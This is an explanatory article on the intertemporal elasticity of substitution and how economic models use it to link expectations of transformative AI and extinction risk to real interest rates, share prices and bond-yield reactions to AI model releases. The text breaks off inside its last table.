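# The intertemporal elasticity of substitution in models of transformative AI and existential risk

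## What the parameter measures and how large it is

The intertemporal elasticity of substitution (IES, written σ) measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. It appears in most models of saving, growth and interest rates. Economists have recently also applied it to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They use it to argue that people who expect such AI should be pushing up interest rates today, and they use its inverse to work out whether a growing economy will spend enough on safety to survive.

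A household that divides its spending between this year and next earns the real interest rate r, the interest rate minus expected inflation, on whatever it saves. When r rises, giving up a unit of consumption now buys more consumption later, so the household moves some spending into next year and its consumption grows faster. The IES, written σ, is the number of percentage points by which consumption growth rises when r rises by one percentage point. With σ = 0.5, a rise in r from 2% to 3% adds half a percentage point to consumption growth. With σ near zero, the household cares most about keeping consumption smooth and barely responds to changes in r.

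### From the household's choice to the Ramsey rule

Economists usually write the household's wellbeing in a given year as

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ)

where C is consumption and γ, the curvature, sets how fast the value of an extra unit falls as consumption rises. At γ = 1 the formula divides zero by zero, but as γ approaches 1 it approaches the natural logarithm of C, so economists use u(C) = ln C there and call it log utility. Marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, is the derivative of this function, C^(−γ).

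Now let the household consume one unit less this year and save it. It loses C₁^(−γ) of wellbeing. Next year it gets back 1 + r units, each worth C₂^(−γ), and it marks these down by its pure time preference ρ, the rate at which people discount future wellbeing merely because it comes later. If the household had already chosen the best split, this small shift leaves it neither better nor worse off:

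C₁^(−γ) = C₂^(−γ) × (1 + r) / (1 + ρ)

Rearranging gives (C₂/C₁)^γ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, turns this into γg = r − ρ, where g is consumption growth. So g = (r − ρ)/γ, and one more point on r adds 1/γ points to growth. That is the definition of the IES, hence σ = 1/γ. Solving for r gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

A single household takes r as given and adjusts the growth of its consumption. In a whole economy, expected growth also affects r. If everyone expects to be richer next year, everyone wants to save less or borrow more. They cannot all borrow at once, so r rises until people are content with the consumption available. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, illustrate the rule with σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Growth of 1% per head then implies a real interest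 rate of 2%, not far from the rate in rich countries at the time.

### One number with three meanings

In this utility function, γ determines three things. It sets how strongly people want to smooth consumption over time, because σ = 1/γ. It sets their aversion to risk, because the faster extra consumption loses value, the more a loss hurts compared with how much an equal gain helps. It also sets how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer, and the argument about safety spending depends on whether γ exceeds 1. The table shows all three for several values of γ, with ρ at 1% and consumption growth at 2%.

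| γ | σ | Real interest rate | Marginal utility after consumption doubles, as a share of its old level | Largest loss a person would risk on a coin flip to double consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 71% | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 4% | 35% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 21% | 0.1% | 7% |

The bottom row is hard to believe. It implies that people would refuse a gamble with equal chances of doubling their consumption and cutting it by 8%, and that the real interest rate is 21%. Precautionary saving, the extra saving people do because the future is uncertain, lowers that rate by only a few points, because aggregate consumption in rich countries is fairly steady. Yet some of the most careful estimates of σ are around 0.1.

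One response is to deny that a single γ applies to every kind of choice. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, tested this in a telephone survey of 278 Americans in February 2005, and asked 207 of them the same questions again in August to see how much of the variation was error. The questions covered safe and risky jobs, what $1,000 means to a poorer and a richer family, gifts to grown children, and paying a bill now or a year later. Median curvature ranged from 0.6 for choices over time, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.7, to 13.2 for gifts to children. People's curvature over time was also almost uncorrelated with their curvature in the other areas. The researchers acknowledge that hypothetical questions like these are difficult and sensitive to wording, so the gaps between the medians are more informative than any one median.

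Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin had already published a utility function that separates attitudes to time from attitudes to risk in 1989, and Philippe Weil proposed a similar one around the same time. Their household evaluates the future in two steps. It first replaces the uncertain future with the sure amount it would accept instead, and a risk-aversion parameter determines how far that amount falls below the average outcome. It then weighs the sure amount against consumption today, using σ. Economists call such preferences recursive because the value of today depends on the value of tomorrow, which depends on the value of the day after. Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2023) describe a growing theoretical literature that assumes them. A person with Epstein–Zin preferences can strongly dislike risk and still accept a very uneven path of consumption. The standard function is the special case in which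 risk aversion equals 1/σ. Chow and colleagues note that the link between growth and interest rates still depends on the IES under these preferences, so evidence about risk aversion cannot simply replace evidence about σ.

### Estimates from zero to above one

The obvious way to estimate σ is to check whether consumption grows faster when the expected real interest rate is high. Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, did this with twentieth-century American data and found no strong evidence that σ is above zero. Expected returns on shares, Treasury bills and savings accounts varied over the postwar decades, but consumption growth hardly changed. Hall argued that earlier, larger estimates came from unsuitable methods. His own method assumes that utility adds up separately across periods, consumption is lognormal and the interest rate is normally distributed (Struyven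 2012, *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution (EIS)*, MIT class notes). Other economists in the 1980s, also using aggregate American data, reported estimates ranging from below zero to 10.

Part of the trouble is that interest rates tend to rise in booms, when incomes and spending are changing for other reasons. Best, Cloyne and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the elasticity of intertemporal substitution using mortgage notches*, avoided this problem by studying British mortgages, whose interest rate jumps once the loan passes certain fractions of the home's value. A borrower just above a threshold can get the lower rate by borrowing a little less, which means consuming a little less now. The more strongly borrowers want smooth consumption, the fewer will do this. Best and colleagues inferred an average σ of about 0.1 from the number who bunch just below the thresholds, with little variation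 across the population.

The newest work finds even less response, but it also gives a reason not to read the response as a preference. Crawley and Gamber (2025), in *Household Consumption Does Not Respond Directly to Interest Rates*, a Federal Reserve paper revised in June 2026, traced spending, income and interest rates after ten monetary, fiscal and technology shocks. Once they had accounted for changes in labour income, they found no direct response to interest rates at any horizon. The households in their structural model nevertheless have log utility, so σ is 1 by assumption. The response disappears because the estimates imply that households almost never update what they expect interest rates to be. Someone may be quite willing to shift consumption between years and simply not be watching the rate. (This explains the mortgage result less well, since people choosing a mortgage usually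 see the rates on offer.)

A large response of consumption to interest rates would not settle the size of σ either. *How Do Interest Rates Affect Consumption?* (Foulis, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) found that a one-point cut in British mortgage rates raises consumption by 3% over the following six months, mostly because households borrow against higher house prices. An estimate of σ based on that figure would largely reflect the housing market.

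Estimates also depend on whose behaviour the data record. In *Cross-country heterogeneity in intertemporal substitution*, Havranek, Horvath and colleagues (2015) collected 2,735 estimates from 169 published studies covering 104 countries. They found that income and participation in asset markets best explained the differences between countries. People in rich countries, and in countries where many households own shares, shift more of their consumption when expected returns change. They also found larger values in studies restricted to rich households or asset holders. A family with no savings and no access to credit cannot move consumption between years, whatever it would prefer. Asset holders are arguably the right people to study for the argument about interest rates, because their trading sets bond prices.

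The US average in this collection is 0.594 across 1,429 estimates, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation that relies on it. That average is probably too high. Theory rules out a negative σ, so researchers who get one have reason to distrust it and leave it out, while an estimate that is too large by the same margin looks plausible and they submit it for publication. Crawley and Gamber cite a separate meta-analysis by Havránek, which found that estimates of the elasticity are low after correction for this publication bias.

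Estimates from surveys are higher than those from mortgage data. *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution in the Euro Area* (Marencak and Nghiem, 2024) estimates the household's optimality condition directly from a survey of consumers' expectations, and puts the elasticity at 0.7 to 0.8 for the euro area as a whole. The values are lower in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands than in France, Spain and Italy.

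γ can also be estimated from working hours. If wages rise by 1%, each hour of work buys 1% more, but a worker who lives on wages also already consumes 1% more, so marginal utility falls by γ%. The reward for an extra hour, in wellbeing, therefore changes by (1 − γ)%. If γ were 10, a 1% raise would cut that reward by 9% and people would work far less as they grew richer, which they do not. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied this reasoning to thirty-three sets of published estimates and got an average γ of 0.71. The average rises to 0.97 if consumption and work are as complementary as the evidence on job loss, disability and retirement allows. He puts the upper bound at 2.

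In the standard utility function, a γ of 1 means a σ of 1, ten times the mortgage figure. Chetty, however, says that his bound leaves the IES unrestricted, because his derivation allows one year's consumption to affect the enjoyment of the next year's. He also discusses a 2002 paper by Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball on the same tension, which showed that a low σ fits observed working hours only if consumption and work are strong complements or if utility is not separable across time. Either way, the standard function cannot fit both a low σ and observed working hours.

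*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies that separate risk aversion from intertemporal substitution. After correcting for publication bias, it finds a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. Because these studies separate the two parameters, the reciprocal of γ is not an estimate of σ.

Finance also commonly uses values of σ above 1. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, whose 2004 model Kimball and colleagues cite as a leading application of Epstein–Zin preferences, set σ at 1.5 and risk aversion far higher. They chose a σ above 1 so that news of faster growth would raise share prices. When σ is below 1, such news can lower share prices in these models, because investors' higher discount rate outweighs the larger future profits. The support for a σ above 1 comes from how well the model reproduces asset prices, but studies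 that observe saving and borrowing directly mostly find lower values.

### What AI modellers choose

In GATE, a planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. A higher γ makes the planner less willing to consume less today to benefit people who will be much richer, which slows investment in AI. Epoch AI's default γ is 1.45 in its list of parameters and 1.5 in the accompanying text, so σ is about two-thirds. The American average σ of 0.594 would by itself imply a γ of about 1.7. Epoch AI uses a lower γ because σ appears to rise with income and the economy in the model gets rich quickly. It labels the parameter "relative risk aversion", although the evidence for its value concerns substitution over time. Users can set γ between 1 and 6, which excludes any σ above 1, including the values common in finance.

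Chow and colleagues say that economists usually set σ between 0.2 and 2, which corresponds to a γ between 0.5 and 5. Under the Ramsey rule, an extra percentage point of growth therefore raises the real interest rate by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, depending on γ.

All estimates from observed behaviour come from economies where consumption grows by a few percent a year. At the 30% annual growth that some economists associate with transformative AI, consumption would double in less than three years. The standard function assumes that γ is the same at every level of consumption, which lets a modeller use any growth rate. Breunig and Freestone (2019) tested this assumption on Australian households by checking whether the share of risky assets changes with wealth. After allowing for measurement error, they could not reject a constant γ. However, their test concerns risk and compares households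 within one slowly growing economy.

A question in the survey by Kimball and colleagues comes closest to asking about explosive growth. Respondents imagined that a new job would double their family's income and spending within a year, and chose between paying $200 for a necessary purchase now and paying a larger sum after the raise. Someone with no impatience and the median curvature (γ) of 0.6 would agree to pay up to about $303 later, and someone with a γ of 1.5 up to about $566. But respondents were imagining a raise for one family in an otherwise ordinary economy, where the family could in principle find a lender. If everyone's income were about to double, there would be nobody to lend.

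## The case that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people write about AI risk, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They turned the post into a paper that November, and its latest version is from June 2026.

The paper considers two outcomes. Aligned AI, which pursues goals that match human values, raises the growth of world output above 30% a year, a threshold from the researcher Tom Davidson. Unaligned AI kills everyone. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, because they will hardly need the money if they become very rich and can't use it if they die. Fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates rise. Rates on any bond that matures after the change rise as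 soon as people expect it. Both expectations push rates in the same direction, so an observer doesn't need to know whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

### The rise if the outcome were certain

Suppose everyone knows that consumption will grow by 30% a year, and pure time preference is 1%. The Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, then gives these real interest rates:

| σ | r at 2% growth | r at 30% growth | Rise in percentage points |
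|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 14 |
| 1 | 3% | 31% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 61% | 56 |

The IES changes the size of the rise but never its sign, because g/σ increases with g for any positive σ. Even the smallest rise in the table is very large compared with the data that Chow and colleagues used for the post, in which real rates never went above 5%. The rule is an approximation that works best for small numbers, and at σ = 0.5 the exact formula gives a real rate of 71%. The mortgage estimate of σ, about 0.1, would imply a real rate of 301%, which is a reason to distrust the combination of certain growth, a constant γ and a very low σ.

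Extinction affects rates differently. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. At an interest rate of zero, this person can borrow $10 and expect to repay only $5 on average, so borrowing looks like a bargain. It stops being one only when the interest rate reaches 100%. More generally, let the hazard rate δ be the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given survival so far. A saver collects only after surviving, so for small values of δ the rule becomes

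r = ρ + δ + g/σ

Extinction risk enters the Ramsey rule through δ, which is not divided by the IES as growth is. A 3% yearly chance of extinction therefore adds about three percentage points to the real interest rate, whatever the IES. This applies only to extinction or something equally final. A disaster that leaves survivors can lower rates, because people save to prepare for it.

The argument does not depend on a single representative household. Chow and colleagues consider models in which people cannot insure against losing their income, and others in which each generation saves for its own old age. In the simplest versions of both, an added term shifts the level of r, but an extra percentage point of growth still raises r by 1/σ percentage points. Rates can still rise if consumers don't notice what is coming, as long as bond traders do.

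Firms may also push rates up, since productive AI makes it worth borrowing to build data centres. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, quote a speech in which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave both reasons AI could raise rates: firms would invest more, and households expecting higher wages would save less. Barr had raised his own estimate of the long-run real rate, but only modestly.

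### The rise if the outcome is only possible

Nobody is certain that transformative AI will arrive by a given date, and this uncertainty makes the IES matter much less. Chow and colleagues do not give the example below, but it follows from the same reasoning about marginal utility as the Ramsey rule.

Take a bond that pays one unit of consumption in 30 years. Suppose there is a probability p that AI will by then have made consumption M times what it would otherwise be. One more unit is then worth only M^(−γ) times as much to its owner. The bond's price today averages over both futures, so it falls to (1 − p) + p × M^(−γ) of what it would be without AI. Spread over 30 years, this raises the yield, the yearly return from buying the bond now and holding it until it pays, by

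−ln[(1 − p) + p × M^(−γ)] / 30

Let M be 13.8, as it would be after ten years of 30% growth on top of ordinary growth. The table gives the rise in the yield in percentage points a year. In the last column, AI causes extinction instead of a boom.

| Probability | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
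| 100% | 4.4 | 8.7 | 17.5 | no limit |

In each row, extinction raises the interest rate the most because it makes the bond's payment worthless. With a 50% chance of AI, half of the possible futures are ordinary ones in which the bond keeps its usual value, so its price can fall by half at most, which is 2.3% a year over 30 years. A boom has almost as large an effect. Someone 13.8 times richer values the payment at 7% of the usual amount if γ is 1, and at 0.5% if γ is 2. Both values are so near zero that the difference hardly affects the price. The choice of γ matters a great deal only when the boom is almost certain, because the ordinary futures then add little to the price.

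Andrews and Farboodi (2026) derive the limiting case in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. In their model, extinction and unlimited abundance affect bond prices identically, because in both cases the bond's payment makes no difference to anyone's wellbeing.

The forum post has a fuller calculation that sets σ to 1. Output grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. The yearly chance that it arrives is 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, based on a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. On arrival there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. In this model, the 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. Raising the chance that the AI is unaligned from zero to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, for the same reason that the columns for γ = 2 and extinction above are similar.

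The date of arrival matters far more. Assuming the yearly chance stays constant, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 (roughly 7% a year) adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance by 2027 (roughly 13% a year) adds 13. As a rule of thumb, the long-term real rate rises by about the yearly probability of transformative AI.

By the same rule, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds only half a percentage point to bond yields in the model. Yields move that much for many ordinary reasons, so they cannot be used to detect a chance that small. Halperin accepts a similar limit in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026. He thinks an expected rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates, and he uses rates only to rule out extreme growth within a short time.

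### Why share prices are a worse signal

It may seem more natural to look at the share prices of AI companies and chipmakers. But faster growth raises both a share's future dividends and the interest rate at which buyers discount them. If dividends grow at the same steady rate g as consumption, a share costs its dividend divided by r − g. Substituting the Ramsey rule for r gives

price–dividend ratio = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

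If γ is above 1 (σ below 1), faster growth lowers the ratio. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% cuts it from 33 to about 3. With γ = 1, the two effects cancel and the ratio stays at 100. Faster growth raises the ratio only if σ exceeds 1, and then the formula soon stops working. With γ = 0.5 and the same ρ, growth of 2% forever already makes the price infinite. (One sentence in the November 2023 paper reverses the threshold, but the example after it, in which σ is 0.1 and share prices fall, is correct.) Whether good news about AI should raise or lower share prices therefore depends on whether the low estimates of σ from household behaviour or the values above 1 common in finance are right. For bonds, σ affects only the size of the price change.

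The risk of extinction also makes share prices harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless. Hope of large profits can raise prices while fear of extinction lowers them, so a price that does not move could reflect strong expectations of both. The company that builds transformative AI may also be privately owned, may have promised to give away its profits above some limit, or may lose them to a government that nationalises it.

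High prices for AI shares may partly reflect fear of AI rather than optimism about it. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen models an AI boom that multiplies total consumption but shrinks the share that ordinary households receive. These households cannot buy into the private AI companies, so they value publicly traded AI shares as partial insurance against being displaced, which may raise the price of those shares.

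### Evidence that expected growth moves real rates

Andrews and Farboodi cite five earlier studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found only a modest or even negative link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues blame the way such studies measure real rates. Researchers usually take the yield on an ordinary bond and subtract a forecast extrapolated from past inflation. In September 2023 this method would have put expected American inflation at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Short-term rates cause another problem, because when a central bank raises rates to cool the economy, high real rates coincide with low growth, the reverse of the long-run relationship.

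Chow and colleagues therefore used ten-year bonds and measured the real rate in two ways. Inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, give a real rate directly, but few countries have issued them for long. For a larger sample they took ordinary bonds and subtracted inflation forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters and whose data cover 89 countries over about 30 years. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk that the government would default. They then ran regressions to find how many points the real rate rises for each extra point of growth that forecasters expect over the same ten years:

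| | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers trust the regressions in changes most, because errors in measuring default risk distort levels more. Those coefficients average 0.53, which implies a σ of about 1.9, since the coefficient equals 1/σ in the standard model. That is nearly twenty times the mortgage estimate. Errors in measuring expected growth probably push the coefficient towards zero, which would make σ look too high. If a coefficient of 0.53 held for any amount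 of growth, going from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to the real rate, close to the figure for σ = 2. But no country's forecasters expected anything like 30% growth, and changes in expected growth explain only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates.

These regressions do not prove that expected growth raises rates, since something else could move both. To test for causation, Chow and colleagues planned to use announcements of new patents, which should change expected growth without affecting rates in other ways. They report in their introduction that the results support the theory, but the patent section of the November 2023 version is marked as in progress and has no coefficients. Andrews and Farboodi describe the cross-country results in the 2026 version as correlations. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds also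 preceded faster realised growth over the following decade, but the ten-year periods overlap heavily, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points.

The evidence about extinction is more indirect, because nobody can observe how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how much the bond market would react to a danger that everyone shares.

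### Growth that leaves marginal utility high

Growth raises real rates only if it makes an extra unit of consumption less valuable. Chow and colleagues concede that it might not in two cases.

In the first, people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else. A boom that makes everyone richer by the same amount leaves each person's relative position unchanged. An extra unit of consumption is worth as much as before, so nobody has a reason to save less. This is an extreme assumption, and rates would still rise if people also cared about their absolute level of consumption.

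New goods are a more serious problem. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. Someone who already has plenty of food and clothing gains little from more of either, but might gain a great deal from a drug that adds ten healthy years. If AI makes such products possible, it can make sense to save for them however rich one expects to be. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that a steady supply of new products can keep marginal utility high even as consumption grows without limit. The prospect of aligned AI would then have no effect on real rates.

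New products would matter even if they only partly offset the fall in the value of extra consumption. Suppose that after the boom in the earlier example, they kept the value of an extra unit of consumption at half its usual level, instead of the 7% that γ = 1 implies. A 50% chance of the boom would then raise the 30-year yield by about 1 point instead of 2.1. Existing estimates of σ don't show how likely this is, because they come from people deciding when to buy goods that already exist. But the possibility is not far-fetched, since Halperin himself hopes for major medical progress and "all sorts of new consumer goods". New products would not change the effect of extinction risk, which raises rates regardless of what there is to buy.

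### Two readings of low rates

At the end of 2022 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%, below the 2.8% that the forum post's model gives without AI. Chow and colleagues put little weight on that gap, because simple models of this kind usually overstate the level of real rates. They found it more telling that rates showed no sign of the extra three points implied by Cotra's forecast. They suggested that either transformative AI is probably further off than many AI researchers believe, or investors are badly wrong.

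They preferred the first, because market prices have sometimes reflected information that nobody had announced. After the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461%, and the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred that the bombs used lithium. Investors could also profit greatly from mispriced interest rates. If long-term rates ought to be three percentage points higher, those who bet against American government bonds could gain about $1 trillion in total.

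Several readers of the post doubted that anyone was trying to take that money. One argued that prices reflect only what traders have thought about, and that almost none of them had a probability of transformative AI in mind. Another pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street does not make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. Readers also disagreed about whether share prices had reacted too slowly to COVID-19 in early 2020.

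A bet against bonds also pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings, so it offers little to someone who expects sudden extinction. That person does better to borrow now and spend the money, for example on AI safety research, as Chow and colleagues suggest to philanthropists. But few people can borrow enough to move a national bond market.

By March 2026 the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, and Halperin still favoured the first explanation. He told the Mercatus Center that markets were not pricing in explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty, though he thought it quite possible later. He added that people in San Francisco were betting tens of billions of dollars that it would come soon.

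## The case that rates could stay low, and what bond yields have done

In interpreting the 30-year yield, Halperin assumes that investors who expected explosive growth would have pushed it higher. These investors might not have done so if they were very unsure how AI would affect their consumption, or if they expected the gains to go to other people.

### How uncertainty lowers rates

The Ramsey rule treats growth as certain. Suppose instead that g is only the average, and that actual growth varies around it with variance Var. A bad outcome raises marginal utility by more than an equally good outcome lowers it, which is why precautionary saving pushes the real rate down. If growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if the logarithm of consumption does), the average of the future's marginal utility works out at exp(−γg + γ²Var/2) times today's, and the rule becomes

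r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Halving the IES, σ, doubles the effect of growth on the interest rate and quadruples the effect of uncertainty, which lowers the rate through precautionary saving. In ordinary times the precautionary effect is small. If consumption growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and σ is 0.5, it lowers the rate by 0.08 percentage points.

AI could make the precautionary term much larger, especially if people don't know the long-run growth rate. Good and bad years partly cancel out over two decades, but a mistake about the long-run rate affects every year. Andrews and Farboodi show in their appendix that, with this uncertainty, the term grows in proportion to the number of years. The table assumes average growth of 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and gives each term's effect on the real rate in percentage points.

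| σ | γ | Growth | Uncertainty, if each year is independent | Uncertainty, if the long-run rate is unknown (20-year bond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | +5 | −0.03 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | +10 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +20 | −0.5 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | +50 | −3 | −63 |
| 0.1 | 10 | +100 | −13 | −250 |

If the long-run growth rate is unknown, uncertainty outweighs growth once σ drops below 0.25. That result should not be taken very seriously, though, because it depends on probabilities too small for anyone to have well-founded beliefs about. At σ = 0.2, most of the effect comes from futures in which consumption shrinks by about 15% a year for 20 years. Those futures lie five standard deviations below the average, and under a normal distribution, their probability is less than one in three million.

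Uncertainty about the size of a boom can't push rates below what they would be without AI. If AI at worst left growth unchanged, people would never value the bond's payment more than they would without AI. Rates fall below that level only if people see some chance that AI will make them poorer than they would otherwise be.

A moderate chance is enough. Take the 30-year bond from the earlier example, where a 50% chance of a boom that makes people 13.8 times richer raised the yield by 1.5 to 2.3 points. Now let 10 of those 50 percentage points be a chance that AI instead halves the consumption of the people who buy the bond. The yield then changes as follows:

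| γ | σ | Change in the 30-year yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | +1.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

Here the IES affects whether rates rise or fall, which it never does with growth or extinction alone. The direction changes at a σ of about 0.43, well inside the range of published estimates.

Part of this is really about risk aversion, which Epstein–Zin preferences separate from the IES. If α is risk aversion and growth is independent from year to year, the precautionary term becomes

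(Var/2) × [α + (α − 1)/σ]

Setting α = 1/σ recovers the standard term. With α = 1, the term is Var/2 whatever the IES. With σ = 1.5 and α = 10, values like those common in finance, the growth in the first table adds 6.7 points to the rate and independent yearly uncertainty subtracts 2 points. In the standard function at the same σ, that uncertainty subtracts only 0.06 points. So a high IES does not rule out strong precautionary saving. A low IES still strengthens it when α is above 1, but the term grows with 1/σ instead of 1/σ².

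### When the gains go to someone else

AI could greatly raise average income while making most people poorer. The interest rate on safe bonds would then depend on what bond buyers expect to happen to their own incomes. Caleb Maresca of New York University analyzed such a case in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*.

In Maresca's model, some people own productive capital, while others live on their wages and have no access to risky capital markets. Once AI can do most human work, output rises sharply and income moves from wages to capital. Wage earners stand to lose their livelihood, so they save as much as they can beforehand. Because they cannot buy risky capital, they have to put their savings into safe assets. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca describing this as "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing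 power". The increased demand for safe assets lowers the safe interest rate.

In the baseline version, the interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%. Bond yields fall a little at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

If we apply the Ramsey rule to the wage earners alone, with ρ = 1% and no uncertainty, a real rate of zero requires them to expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year if σ is 1, by 0.5% if σ is 0.5, and by 0.1% if σ is 0.1. Precautionary saving lowers the rate further, so they may not need to expect any decline on average. A lower IES makes it easier to reconcile a booming economy with a safe rate near zero.

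*Hedging the Singularity* has a similar mechanism and sets γ to 4. Chen specified the model, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. The AI boom raises total consumption by half but halves the share that ordinary households receive, so their consumption falls by 25%. An extra unit of consumption is then worth 3.2 times as much to them. With these numbers, a 1% annual chance of such a boom and no chance of extinction would lower the one-year safe rate by about 2.1 points. With γ = 1, the rate would fall by only 0.3 points.

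The behavior of capital owners is a doubtful part of this story. If they can borrow at almost no interest and earn 20% more on shares, they have a strong reason to borrow heavily, and expecting to be much richer gives them another. That borrowing would push the safe rate back up. For the rate to stay near zero, something has to hold them back, such as the risk of losing the money or limits on what lenders will accept as collateral.

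In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca reached the opposite result. Each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI arrives, so households compete to accumulate capital beforehand. The extra saving lowers the rent that capital earns, and would normally lower interest rates too. But capital now also brings a claim on future AI labour, and lenders want compensation for giving up that claim. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before any breakthrough has occurred, compared with about 3% without this competition. They rise further if wealth matters more for the division of AI labour.

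In both papers, people save because they fear losing their wages, but the papers differ in which assets people can buy. Rates rise if everyone can buy a stake in AI and fall if many people can buy only safe assets. According to Blockworks, Maresca thinks the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Since that range runs from zero to 16%, a low rate by itself is weak evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI.

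### What yields did when new models came out

Changes in yields may be more informative than their level. Andrews and Farboodi studied yields on American government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction, yields should rise when a model turns out better than they thought. Instead, yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

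Much of the decline came in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that information leaked, since labs let some outsiders test their models early.

To separate good news from bad, they used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. If bad news simply had the opposite effect, yields would have risen around the other 13, but they did not. Even those 13 may have been mildly good news, because the probability that forecasters gave to human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 around the 17.

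Thirty events is a small sample in a period when inflation, wars and banking trouble also moved bond yields. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4. Andrews and Farboodi therefore redrew the release dates at random 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce such large falls. After a correction for testing many maturities at once, the falls around all 30 releases were significant in a window of 15 trading days on either side (p = 0.039) but not in one of 30 days (p = 0.13). For the 17 good-news releases, the falls were significant in both windows (p = 0.007 and 0.04). Leaving out any single release had little effect on the size of the falls, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made them statistically insignificant.

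What the falls imply about growth depends directly on the IES. In a simple model with one representative investor, the average release lowered long-term real rates by 0.098 points. If lower growth expectations caused all of this, then 0.098 equals γ times the fall in expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi set γ to 2 and get a fall of 0.049 points in annual consumption growth. Other values give:

| γ | σ | Fall in expected growth per release | Total over 30 releases |
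|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.196 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.098 | 2.9 |
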